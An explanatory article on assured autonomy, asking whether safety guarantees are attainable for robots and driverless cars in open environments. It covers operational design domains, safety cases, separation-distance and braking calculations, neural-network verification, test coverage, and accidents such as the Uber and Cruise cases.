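# Assured autonomy in unstructured environments: can high-confidence safety guarantees be had where conditions cannot be listed in advance?

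## What assurance means and what makes an environment unstructured

Assured autonomy is the part of engineering concerned with showing that machines operating without a person at the controls, such as driverless cars, delivery robots and inspection drones, are safe enough to use. It draws on control theory, software verification, machine learning and system safety. Much of the difficulty comes from where the machine works. A welding robot behind a fence encounters the same few conditions every day, so its makers can list them. A robot carrying parcels along a pavement encounters dogs, scaffolding, ice, small children and so many other things that nobody can list them all in advance. Researchers disagree on whether strong safety guarantees are possible in such places.

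### The vocabulary

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025), a report of a Manchester workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, describes autonomy as a system's capacity to reach goals while operating independently of outside control. Autonomy comes in degrees. According to *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), automation often follows predefined sequences in structured settings, while newer machines have to make decisions that depend on context in less structured ones. The demand for autonomy therefore tends to arise where safety is hardest to show.

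Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system has a stated property such as safety. A passenger who has taken fifty uneventful rides in a driverless car may feel confident that it is safe but has little assurance, because fifty rides are weak evidence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) also requires that the confidence apply to a system operating within its defined scope and last throughout the system's life.

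For vehicles and robots, that scope is the operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions for which engineers design the system. A car's ODD might name road types, a geographic area, a speed range, weather and time of day. An ODD such as "urban streets, daylight, no snow" includes endless situations that it doesn't list, and engineers still have to check how well their tests cover them.

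A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. It is one kind of assurance case. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes an assurance case as claims about a system, justified by an argument based on evidence. For the parcel robot, the top claim might be that it does not injure pedestrians in a certain district. Smaller claims would support this one, such as that the robot detects people, stops in time and detects its own faults. Test records and calculations would support the smaller claims, and the case must explain why they do.

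The last term, "learned component", means a part of the system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data and not from a written specification. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) uses the example of spotting a human in a camera image, which is hard to specify by hand, so engineers train a network on examples. Verification normally checks a component against its specification, but a safety engineer cannot check this network that way because no sound and complete specification exists for "looks like a person".

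A machine with such a part may still be safe, because safety is a property of the whole machine in its setting. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that attention has drifted from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" and should return to safe use. A parcel robot with a mediocre pedestrian detector may be acceptable if it weighs little, moves at walking pace and has a bumper that cuts the motor on contact.

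### Three kinds of guarantee

People use the word "guarantee" for a proof under stated assumptions, for a statistical bound at a stated confidence, and for a reasoned case that someone judges sufficient. Suppose that the parcel robot has a top speed of 1.5 metres per second. Its makers might offer any of these:

- If the sensors report every obstacle within 2 metres, the controller reacts within 0.2 seconds and the brakes always slow the robot by at least 1.5 metres per second squared, then the robot stops before it touches anything that is standing still.
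- With 95% confidence, the robot hits a person on fewer than one delivery in 10,000, provided that future deliveries resemble the 30,000 test deliveries on which it hit nobody.
- The robot is acceptably safe for this district because it is light and slow, its makers have looked for hazards and put a measure against each one, trials support those measures, and an independent assessor accepts the argument.

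The proof is one line of school physics. At speed $v$, with reaction time $\tau$ and braking deceleration $a$, the robot needs a distance of $v\tau + v^2/2a$ to stop. Here that is 0.3 metres before the brakes engage and 0.75 metres after, for a total of 1.05 metres, well under 2. On ice, though, the brakes might manage only 0.5 metres per second squared, and the robot would then need 2.55 metres. The theorem is still true, and no experience on the street could refute it, but it no longer applies to this robot because the braking it assumes is not available on ice.

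*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) describes a weak point of this sort in each kind of guarantee. Deterministic checking is sound only relative to a formal description, and it does not establish that the description is faithful. Statistical acceptance needs stated assumptions about sampling and a fixed configuration, so the robot's one-in-10,000 figure is no longer valid once it snows or the software changes. A person's recorded acceptance gives a result authority but does not make it correct, because the assessor may have missed the same hazard as the makers.

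In practice, a single machine needs more than one kind of assurance. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, a report of the Computing Community Consortium, a US body of computing researchers, observe that engineers may be able to verify a vehicle's control module formally, but that verification of perception by neural networks would necessarily be statistical. They call for methods that combine these results into a guarantee for the whole vehicle. Combining them is awkward for the robot because its braking proof assumes that the sensors report every obstacle. If the sensors feed a neural network, only statistics can support that assumption, so the guarantee for the whole robot is also statistical, however rigorous the braking proof is.

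The answer to the title question therefore depends on the kind of guarantee. A proof is possible almost anywhere if one assumes enough, so disputes about proofs are over the assumptions. A statistical bound is possible wherever one can take a fair sample, but people may dispute whether the sample represents future conditions and how low a failure rate it can support. One can always write a safety case, but what justifies an assessor in believing it is a separate question.

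### Degrees of structure

An environment is structured when its relevant conditions are limited and controlled enough that someone can list them before operation. It is unstructured, or open, when nobody can list them all and they may change. Most real places lie somewhere between, and it helps to ask four separate questions about them.

An environment is unstructured when engineers cannot list its conditions in advance. Li and colleagues report that enumerating every scenario is not feasible for vehicles in traffic or robots among people. An environment is also less structured if its conditions change, because a list that was complete in March may be out of date by June. Other agents may not cooperate. Drivers on a motorway mostly follow shared rules, but a thief who wants the robot's cargo follows none. Finally, the system may not be able to sense what matters. It acts on its internal picture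 of the world, so listing a hazard that it cannot detect does little good.

Nobody has a unit for structure, so the gradings below are rough.

| Setting | Can engineers list the conditions? | Do they stay the same? | Do other agents cooperate? | Can the system sense what matters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced work cell | Nearly all | Until someone refits the cell | Nobody else is inside | Yes, in known positions |
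| Railway, for a train | Most: track, signals, other trains | Mostly, apart from weather and landslips | Staff do, trespassers don't | Signals yes, a fallen tree round a bend no |
| Motorway | The common ones | Change by the hour | Mostly | Usually, though spray and debris are hard |
| City street | No | Change by the minute | Many don't | In part: parked vans hide people |
| Forest trail | No | Change with season and storm | Few are about, some of them animals | Poorly: grass hides holes |
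| Home | No, and every home differs | Change daily | Adults do, toddlers and pets don't | In part: glass, clutter, a hot pan |

The rows run roughly from structured to unstructured, but they are not a strict ranking. A city street is usually easier to sense than a forest trail because people built it with kerbs, markings and lights, but other agents there are less cooperative. A guarantee that assumes cooperative agents is therefore more likely to hold on the trail, while one that assumes good perception is more likely to hold on the street.

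Structure also depends on the job. A railway is fairly orderly for a train, but much less so for the robot that Abeywickrama and colleagues describe, which patrols beside the line looking for landslips and overgrown vegetation. Workshop participants worried about theft and about trespassers, an uncontrolled factor that human-operated systems can often manage better. The workshop's nuclear example is far more structured, although the stakes are hardly lower. A small wheeled robot photographs a room that holds radioactive material. The stated assumptions include a detailed map of inspection points, a charging station outside the room and stable radiation levels once the robot is inside, all of which a person could check before the robot goes in.

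### How safe is "safe"?

Two numbers haunt this subject, one from aviation and one from the roads.

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on certifying large aircraft, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that normally destroys the aircraft and kills many of the people in it. The average probability of such a condition should be on the order of one in a billion ($10^{-9}$) or less per flight hour, and no single failure may cause it. This limit applies to each failure condition separately, although people often quote it as if it applied to the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how the figure was derived. Aircraft systems accounted for about four accidents in 10 million hours, and the objective became fewer than one, or $10^{-7}$ per hour. A large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 failure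 conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each was allowed a hundredth of that rate, or $10^{-9}$ per hour.

The FAA treats the number as a guideline, so meeting it is some evidence of compliance but not necessarily enough. The number also depends on the environment having a good deal of structure. Applicants have to consider conditions such as turbulence, lightning and precipitation only up to the severity established by certification standards and precedent, and there is no such limit for conditions on a pavement.

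For road vehicles, the benchmark is the fatality rate with human drivers. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or one death for every 91 million miles. In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* put the rate for January to June at 1.02. But the 2025 rate was higher in the second half of the year than in the first, so the full-year figure is the fairer benchmark for now. Both figures are projections that the agency will revise, and both average over very different roads. In the first quarter of 2026, the estimated rate was 0.49 in Massachusetts and 1.60 in Mississippi, so a car that matched the national average would be less safe than the average driver in Massachusetts but safer than the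 average driver in Mississippi.

At an assumed average speed of 30 miles per hour, 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles is about $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, or one death in three million hours of driving. That is about 330 times the aviation figure for a single failure condition and about three times the older objective for all of an aircraft's systems together. The comparison is loose, because an air crash can kill hundreds and because the road figure includes deaths from every cause, such as drunkenness and old tyres, while the aviation objective covers only the aircraft's own systems. Still, "aviation-grade" safety in a driverless car could mean either of two targets a factor of 100 apart, and being as safe as a human driver is a less demanding target than both.

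### The question, and the answers on offer

Topcu and colleagues drew their findings from three workshops, the first in October 2019, and two of those findings together describe the problem. First, they found that open environments amplify every technical challenge. These environments have no clear boundaries, evolve, may change abruptly and may contain adversaries, which makes it harder to specify what the machine should do, verify that it does it and certify the result. Second, they found that assurance depends on context and is not permanent. An assurance argument is useful only for the environment, reasoning assumptions, and fault and threat models its writers considered, and they should say plainly what it does not guarantee. Topcu and colleagues therefore propose continual re-validation.

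These are the judgements of workshop participants, not measurements, but the industry panel that Li and colleagues summarise came to much the same view in 2026. If assurance holds only in its context, and nobody can write down the full context of an open environment, it is unclear what an assurance argument can promise there. Topcu and colleagues add that developers need proper assurance before they can deploy such systems at scale, but can complete that assurance only by deploying at scale.

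There are roughly four views on whether high-confidence safety guarantees are possible in unstructured environments, and some people hold more than one. Pessimists can take their main premise from *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), which says that classical assurance requires a near-complete understanding of critical components and that machine learning does not allow this. A second group accepts that nobody can assure the accuracy of a learned perception system. They would surround it with guards, as *Models Are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) proposes. Guards are simpler, more trusted mechanisms that step in when a safety condition is about to fail. A third group wants to write a mathematical model of the world and prove the system safe under that model. A fourth group thinks engineers should keep the safety argument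 open, monitor in service whether its assumptions still hold, and revise it when they don't. This view draws on Bloomfield and Rushby's continuous, incremental assurance and on the case for run-time monitoring in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025).

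## What a structured environment allows

Factory robots, lifts and driverless metro trains already have strong safety guarantees, and much of their safety comes from the places they work in. Anyone who wants the same guarantees in a street or a home first has to know how those structured environments helped keep the machines safe.

### What the setting contributes

In a structured setting, engineers can list the hazards and plan a measure against each. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of robotics and verification researchers, describes such a list for a robotic arm that grips debris in orbit, with 20 requirements covering matters such as the grasping point, collisions and the force of contact. Even so, physical tests exposed gaps in requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation. In a home, engineers might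 think of stairs, toddlers and hot pans and still miss a helium balloon drifting in front of the camera. A safety case that argues hazard by hazard then has a gap of unknown size.

The inputs are also few, and each stays within known limits. A light curtain across the opening of a work cell has two readings, broken and unbroken, and engineers can check what the controller does for both. A camera can produce more images than anyone could check, so engineers have to use evidence about some images to infer what the system will do with the rest.

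In a structured environment, other agents follow rules or stay away. One of the workshop's examples is a maintenance robot for solar farms that works behind a fence, so its designers can give little attention to people. Without the fence, they would have to predict what people will do, which nobody can do reliably, or plan for the worst anyone might do. A delivery robot that assumed any pedestrian might leap in front of it could not make deliveries.

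In a structured environment, a safe state is always near. When the power to a robot arm is cut, its brakes hold it still within a fraction of a second. A drone that inspects underground mines has no such option, because it has no GPS, may lose its radio signal and cannot hover until someone comes. Its engineers had to assure a function that retraces the drone's path and lands it. That function needs its own safety argument, because hitting the mine's infrastructure on the way could, at worst, cause a fire or explosion.

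Finally, trained people handle the exceptions. A technician clears a jammed work cell with the power off, and in a hospital triage system that Farrell and colleagues describe, software suggests diagnoses but a clinician decides. The machine only has to handle ordinary cases well. When nobody is on hand, it must also handle the rare cases, for which its makers have the least evidence.

### A robot arm and a person on foot

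The rule for how close a moving industrial robot may come to a person relies on all of this. It comes from ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that share space with people, whose content is now in the revised robot safety standard ISO 10218. The robot has to start braking while there is still room for it to come to rest before the person reaches it. In simplified form, the protective separation distance is

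$$S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + M$$

where $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot, $v_r$ the robot's speed towards the person, $t_r$ the time the system takes to react, $t_s$ the time the robot takes to stop, $d_s$ the distance it covers while stopping, and $M$ the margins.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, then brakes steadily to a halt in 0.3 seconds. The illustrative margins are 0.20 metres for an arm that reaches ahead of the point where the sensor detects the body, 0.10 metres for error in measuring the person's position, and 0.02 metres for error in the robot's position.

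| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel until the robot is still | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot's travel before braking starts | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot's travel while braking | 1 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 |
| Margins | 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Total | | 1.21 |

The inputs to this calculation are reliable only because of the cell, though the arithmetic would be the same in a playground. The walking speed holds because trained adults work there and the layout leaves no room to build up speed. The stopping time holds because the robot stands on a firm floor and its makers measured the time with the heaviest load it may carry. The reaction time is the sum of known delays in a fixed scanner, controller and brake. The robot is also no longer dangerous once it has stopped, unlike a car stopped on a level crossing.

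If any of these assumptions fails, the 1.21-metre distance is wrong. Someone running at 4 metres per second needs 2.17 metres, and would reach the robot before it stopped if it began braking at 1.21 metres. If a heavier load doubles the robot's stopping time, someone walking needs 1.84 metres.

The formula also allows for error in measuring a person's position, but it has no term for failing to detect the person at all. This is tolerable in a cell, where nothing else should be moving, so the scanner can treat anything that enters the zone as a person without having to recognise it. On a pavement, the same policy would halt the robot for every leaf and pigeon. Its makers would need a component that distinguishes people from other moving things, and the guarantee would then depend on that component. Farrell and colleagues describe software that monitors this kind of separation distance between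 an overhead robot and a human operator, but in a simulated warehouse.

### What anyone can prove about a neural network

Having few, bounded inputs also makes it possible to prove properties of a neural network. The classic case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, one version of which uses 45 neural networks to issue turning advice. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report on a yearly contest between programs that verify networks, each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft's state, has 300 neurons in six layers, and outputs five scores, the lowest of which determines the advice. Each network is tiny, with about 13,000 parameters.

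In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced a solver called Reluplex and used it to check ten properties of these networks. Each property has the form "for every input in this region, the output meets this condition". One might require that the network never advises an aircraft to carry on when an intruder is close and directly ahead. A proof covers every input in the region, whereas a tester could sample a million inputs and miss one that breaks the property. A finished check yields either a proof or such an input. Single checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

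The difficulty comes from the neurons, which are rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If we know which neurons are "on", the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But 300 neurons can have up to $2^{300}$ (about $2 \times 10^{90}$) combinations of on and off, so a solver has to rule out nearly all of them without examining them individually.

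Many current verifiers compute bounds on a network's output and split the problem where the bounds are too loose. Suppose a verifier has to prove that the toy network $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ never exceeds 1.5 when $x$ is between 0 and 2. A crude bound treats the neurons separately. The first term is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, so $y$ is at most 2, which is too loose to prove the limit. The verifier therefore splits the range at $x = 1$. Below that point, the second neuron is off and $y = x$, which is at most 1. Above it, both neurons are on and $y = x - (x - 1) = 1$. Since $y$ stays below 1.5 in both halves, the proof is complete. Each further split can double the work, so the running time can grow exponentially.

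A proof can cover every state the machine could be in if there are few enough inputs. The 2026 contest includes nine control tasks with two to six state variables. For each, a verifier has to show that a safety condition holds everywhere within the stated bounds.

Networks that classify camera images are harder to verify. VGGNet-16, a well-known image classifier, takes 150,528 numbers as its input. The greater obstacle is that "pedestrian", unlike "intruder dead ahead", has no formula that a verifier could check the network against. Researchers therefore usually try to prove a substitute called local robustness, which means that no change below a certain size to the pixels of a correctly classified image alters the network's answer. Such a proof covers only that image and its near copies, so it does not extend to photographs of other pedestrians.

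Even the substitute is hard to get. The 2026 benchmarks include classifiers that researchers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of thumbnail pictures in ten categories, using methods meant to make proofs easier. One of them classifies 83.5% of test images correctly, but a verifier could prove its answers both correct and robust to changes of 2 steps on a brightness scale of 255 for only 66.0%. For changes of 8 steps, the corresponding figures for a network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%. Another benchmark concerns indoor robots whose camera shifts slightly, by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot travelling at 1 metre per second covers that distance in a hundred-thousandth of a second.

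The largest network in the contest is VGGNet-16, with 138 million parameters. It was also the largest in the 2025 edition, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Its inclusion means only that someone set problems about it, some of which change a single pixel. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US expert report, says network verification is "orders of magnitude behind" current perception models. It adds that the changes that matter in most applications, such as a change in the weather, often cannot be described as simple changes to pixels.

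One workaround is to put an image generator in front of the network and verify the two together. Ladner and colleagues include an example, a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. With the generator attached, the combined system has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers that represent every change in the surroundings. That brings the problem back to the size of ACAS Xu, but a proof would cover only images that the generator can produce. Testing would have to establish whether real taxiways look like those images.

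A proof's reliability also depends on the program that produced it. The contest's organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, and two of the benchmarks exist to catch faulty verifiers. The 2026 runner-up was a verifier built in two months with an AI coding tool.

### Covering the whole operational design domain

When engineers cannot prove that a system is safe, they test it, and someone has to decide how much testing is enough. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) quotes guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that calls for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set". The data must be complete, covering every part of the ODD, and representative, matching the frequencies the ODD prescribes. EASA does not specify how an applicant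 should demonstrate this.

Testing every combination of conditions in an ODD quickly becomes impractical. Suppose that an ODD has 20 parameters, such as speed, rainfall and the height of the sun, and that engineers divide each into 5 ranges. This gives $5^{20}$, or about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$, combinations, which would take three million years to test at one per second. Engineers usually aim to cover every pair of values instead. Twenty parameters form 190 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 4,750. Each test covers 190 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can be enough.

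Relying on pairwise tests means assuming that no failure requires three conditions at once. A detector that fails only when the pedestrian is small, the sun is low and the road is wet could pass a complete set of pairwise tests.

Stefani and colleagues aim to cover every combination of conditions, and make this feasible by removing those that cannot matter. Their example is VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its ODD has five variables: the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time to closest approach and the previous advice. Dividing these variables into ranges gives 55,296,000 combinations. Fixing the intruder's vertical speed and ignoring the previous advice leaves 192,000.

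Physics rules out more combinations. An aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute cannot close a gap of 1,500 feet in ten seconds, so such cases are excluded, along with those in which the aircraft are moving apart. The existing simulation data, 1.97 million rows, covered 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 combinations, or 2.6%. The researchers expected a low figure because nobody had collected the data for this purpose, and their program lists the missing combinations so that engineers can generate tests for them. A combination counts as covered once a single data point falls in it, which shows that somebody tried it but not that the system behaved correctly.

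The physics is sound, but it removes only 60% of the cases that reach it. The earlier step removes 99.7%, partly by assuming that the other aircraft flies level. If the intruder can also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the whole altitude range stays dangerous until about 13 seconds before closest approach, instead of 26. Some cases removed because the aircraft seemed to be moving apart would also have to be restored, because an intruder could dive after an aircraft that is descending below it. The study is a proof of concept and its method can accommodate such cases, but the number of combinations is small in good part because the study assumes that other traffic behaves predictably.

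For representativeness, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compare the data with the prescribed frequencies one parameter at a time. They use the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $P$ is the prescribed share of each range and $Q$ its share in the data. If an ODD prescribes equal amounts of day and night but 80% of the data come from daytime, then $D = 0.5\ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.2) \approx 0.22$. On the scale that the researchers propose, this is "moderate" and calls for more night data. They present the scale as engineering guidance, and no regulator has set these thresholds.

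All these measures are calculated from a list of parameters, so they give no information about a parameter that nobody listed. Suppose a team somehow tests all $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ combinations and then discovers a 21st parameter that matters, also with five ranges, only one of which the tests used. Full coverage falls from 100% to 20% and pairwise coverage from 100% to 92%, although neither the system nor the tests have changed. The pairwise figure looks better, but the same four ranges are untested in both cases.

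### Restricting the setting as the answer

If guarantees depend so heavily on the setting, one answer is to keep autonomous machines in settings that support them. Farrell and colleagues report that most deployed autonomous systems already work under significant constraints on their environment, the people they deal with, or both. This is the judgement of a 30-person workshop held in 2024, which did not count deployed systems. Farrell and colleagues consider many of these constraints deliberate and appropriate engineering choices that make a system feasible to deploy, safe and certifiable.

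The case for restriction is strong because evidence about a place is often much easier to get than evidence about a machine. Anyone can inspect a fence, and a technician can test the lock on a gate in a minute, but nobody knows how to get comparable confidence in a pedestrian detector. A lift is a driverless vehicle that carries untrained people, including small children, all day. Engineers made it safe without any need to recognise passengers, by giving it a shaft and doors that must close before it moves. An operator can also limit the area, speed, weather or users, then relax one limit at a time as evidence accumulates, as companies do with the service areas of driverless cars.

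Restricting where and how a machine operates makes it less useful. The mine drone is valuable because it goes where people should not, and nobody can tidy the mine for it first. In a home, a robot that had to keep 1.21 metres from everyone could not pass a person in a hallway. Slowing it to a quarter of the speed, with the same reaction and stopping times, would only reduce the distance to 1.02 metres, because more than half of the original distance comes from the person's own walking. The alternative is a machine so light and weak that contact does no harm, but it could not lift a patient or carry a full pan. Restrictions can also burden other people. A city could make a street nearly as orderly as a railway by keeping pedestrians off it, but most residents would object.

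A more basic objection is that real settings do not stay within their descriptions. Farrell and colleagues warn that a change in the environment can invalidate earlier verification by taking a system outside its known assumptions. An ODD can also be too coarse from the start. One network in the 2026 verification contest, trained on German traffic signs, classified 96.5% of German test signs correctly, but only 88.2% of Belgian and 81.5% of Chinese ones. Its makers had kept only the types of sign that each country shares with Germany, so an ODD that listed those types would have covered all three sets.

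In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) accept that an ODD only approximates real conditions. They argue that experts can often state the range of each parameter, but that it is almost impossible to define in advance how the parameters depend on one another when processes such as weather are involved. They propose building the ODD from data recorded during operation instead. A new condition belongs to the ODD if it lies close enough to the recorded ones. This captures combinations that experts would miss, but only among the parameters that someone chose to record.

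Work cells change too, as defenders of restriction can point out, but factories cope because someone has the authority to keep the description true. A manager can lock the gate, forbid a heavier load or shut the cell until engineers have checked a new layout. An operator on a public street who writes "no snow" into the ODD can only withdraw the machine when snow starts to fall. That depends on a person or system noticing the snow in time, which is itself a hard problem.

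## The case that high-confidence assurance in open environments is unattainable

Nobody can keep the description of a city street true as a factory manager can with a work cell, and some safety engineers conclude that a machine driving there cannot earn the confidence people have in lifts and flight-control computers. The argument goes like this:

1. High confidence that a system is safe requires a thorough understanding of how it works and what it will meet.
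2. Nobody can fully describe an open environment.
3. A learned component has training examples in place of a specification, so nobody thoroughly understands it either.
4. Testing cannot make up for the missing understanding.
5. So the classical level of confidence, which certifiers expect of flight-control software, is out of reach for a machine that relies on learned components in an open environment.

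No single author makes the argument in quite this form. Bloomfield and Rushby make the argument about understanding and learned components. Simon Burton, a safety researcher at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, makes a large part of the argument about the environment with various co-authors. It helps to keep the two arguments separate, because replacing every neural network with hand-written code would answer the first but not the second.

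### Why confidence requires understanding

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that weak assurance can support a failure rate of about $10^{-3}$, modest assurance $10^{-6}$ and strong assurance $10^{-9}$, though they describe these figures as speculative. The classical method for strong assurance is to show that the design contains few or no faults and infer that failures will be rare. This requires a near-complete understanding of what the critical parts do, how and why they do it, and the environment they do it in.

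Suppose engineers write a program to stop a train before a red signal. They have to show that stopping there prevents collisions on this railway. They then check that the detailed specification achieves this, that the code matches the specification, and that any extra code, such as the unused part of a borrowed software library, does no harm. Each of these has to hold in all circumstances, so engineers have to reason from how the program works rather than rely on a sample of its behaviour.

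How much understanding is necessary depends on how rare failures must be. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many uses of AI need only modest confidence, which statistically valid testing might provide if its assumptions hold. Understanding becomes indispensable when failures must be rarer than testing can demonstrate, so whether driverless cars require it depends largely on the failure rate they must meet.

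The two think that matching human drivers will not satisfy the public. They cite Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, who said that Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year and that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. They therefore find it plausible that driverless cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. The American rate is about $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of driving, so the target would be between $3.3 \times 10^{-9}$ and $3.3 \times 10^{-10}$, close to the aviation figure.

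This prediction about public opinion may be wrong. If people would accept a car twice as safe as a human driver, the target would be about $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$, fifty times the higher of those two figures. As evidence of public sensitivity, Bloomfield and Rushby cite Cruise, a robotaxi company that lost its licence to operate in San Francisco after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. But they add that the company's poor initial response probably contributed to the harsh reaction, so the case is weak evidence that the public will tolerate almost no harm.

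### Three gaps in any description of the road

According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), open environments shift a safety engineer's focus from guaranteeing behaviour within known operating parameters to anticipating novel inputs and unexpected situations. Engineers can tell when they have checked a stated range of speeds, but not when they have anticipated every unexpected situation.

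A description can be incomplete in different ways. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) distinguish between uncertainty that people can express in probabilities, uncertainty that they can describe only as plausible scenarios, and complete ignorance. They also discuss uncertainty about what safe behaviour would be. For a driverless car, this suggests three kinds of gap.

Engineers can know about a hazard without knowing how often it will occur. For example, they know that low sun on a wet road can dazzle a camera, and they can stage the situation on a test track to measure how the car copes. But they may not know how often it will coincide with a child stepping off the kerb in the city where the car will work, so they cannot calculate how much it adds to the risk. More data will reduce this uncertainty.

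**Conditions nobody thought of.** In the Cruise accident, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her under the robotaxi, which dragged her several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any test set would have included pedestrians being thrown under the wheels. They expect that the training included other objects, such as traffic cones, so part of the problem is how well a system generalises from a cone to a person. Engineers can add the condition to their list afterwards, but this does little about the conditions still missing, and difficult cases do not seem to become rarer as people consider more of them.

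**In some conditions, nobody has defined the right behaviour.** A robotaxi is waiting at a red light when a fire engine comes up behind it with its siren on. Even if the developers foresaw this situation and the sensors see everything, someone still has to decide whether the car should cross the line to make room. In 2023, Burton and McDermid cited standard reactions to emergency vehicles as one example of where the standards then in preparation needed more specific guidance. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. More driving data cannot solve this problem unless someone decides which of the recorded behaviours were right. A human driver would decide by thinking about what the rule is for, but before a machine can make that decision, somebody has to make those unstated expectations explicit.

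Nobody can fully describe an open environment, but that doesn't rule out making a safe machine for one, because a safety claim need not mention every condition. "The car never drives faster than it can stop within the road it sees to be clear" covers sofas, cows and fallen trees without listing them. But the claim depends on the car seeing correctly whether the road is clear, and it doesn't cover a cyclist who swerves in from the side. A rule that the car must stay put after any collision might have covered the accident in San Francisco, but someone has to think of the rule, and staying put is wrong on a level crossing.

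Bloomfield and Rushby themselves do not think an open world rules out a rigorous argument. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, holds that the safety case for such a car cannot be deductive because nobody can fully predict the world the car operates in. In a deductive case, the conclusion follows with certainty from the premises. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the case can be deductive if it marks the parts that people have characterised incompletely. Engineers can then monitor those parts in operation or accept them as known risks. This works for the low sun, and for the fire engine once someone notices the question. It is less convincing for conditions nobody thought of, because engineers can't mark a gap they haven't noticed.

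### Examples in place of a specification

According to the National Academies, the specification for a learned component is a set of training examples. The train engineers could check their code against a written specification, but the developers of a pedestrian detector have only a large set of images in which a person, or quite often another program, has marked the pedestrians.

Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the problem to how such components are developed. Developers adjust millions or billions of numerical weights by experiment until the network does well on its examples. They hope that it will then do well on all similar inputs, but no strong method guarantees this. An engineer can explain why the train program has a line that calculates stopping distance and what would happen if that line were wrong, but nobody can do the same for an individual weight in a neural network. The check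 for unwanted code also fails, because nobody can tell which weights serve a requirement and which might do something else on an unfamiliar input.

An accident in Arizona in March 2018 shows what the lack of a specification can mean in practice. An Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to the sequence that Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce from the accident report, the software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then switched between the two, and in the last 2.6 seconds went from bicycle to unknown and back to bicycle. It never established a trajectory for her. A specification would have had to define the correct label for a person pushing a bicycle. Besides its faulty classification, the car had a poor method of combining its sensors, which gave priority first to one and then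 to another. Better methods are now in use, but Bloomfield and Rushby say that nobody knows how to assure those either.

Opacity may not be permanent. Researchers have begun to link recognisable concepts to particular clusters of artificial neurons, but in their June 2025 revision Bloomfield and Rushby considered this work still some way from the understanding that assurance requires. Even a large advance might not be enough. The proofs about the ACAS Xu aircraft networks were possible without explaining the neurons because people could write down what the advice should be. If researchers understood every neuron in a pedestrian detector, they would know exactly how it classifies something as a pedestrian, but they would still need a standard for judging whether it was right.

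Other engineers believe that careful training, analysis and testing can justify confidence in learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the trustworthiness perspective and see a continuum between it and their own dependability perspective. They welcome the work, but do not think it amounts to assurance in most current applications.

### 97.0% and one in a billion

The National Academies report that the best computer-vision algorithm classifies 97.0% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of $10^{-9}$, or 99.9999999% correct. They conclude that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap.

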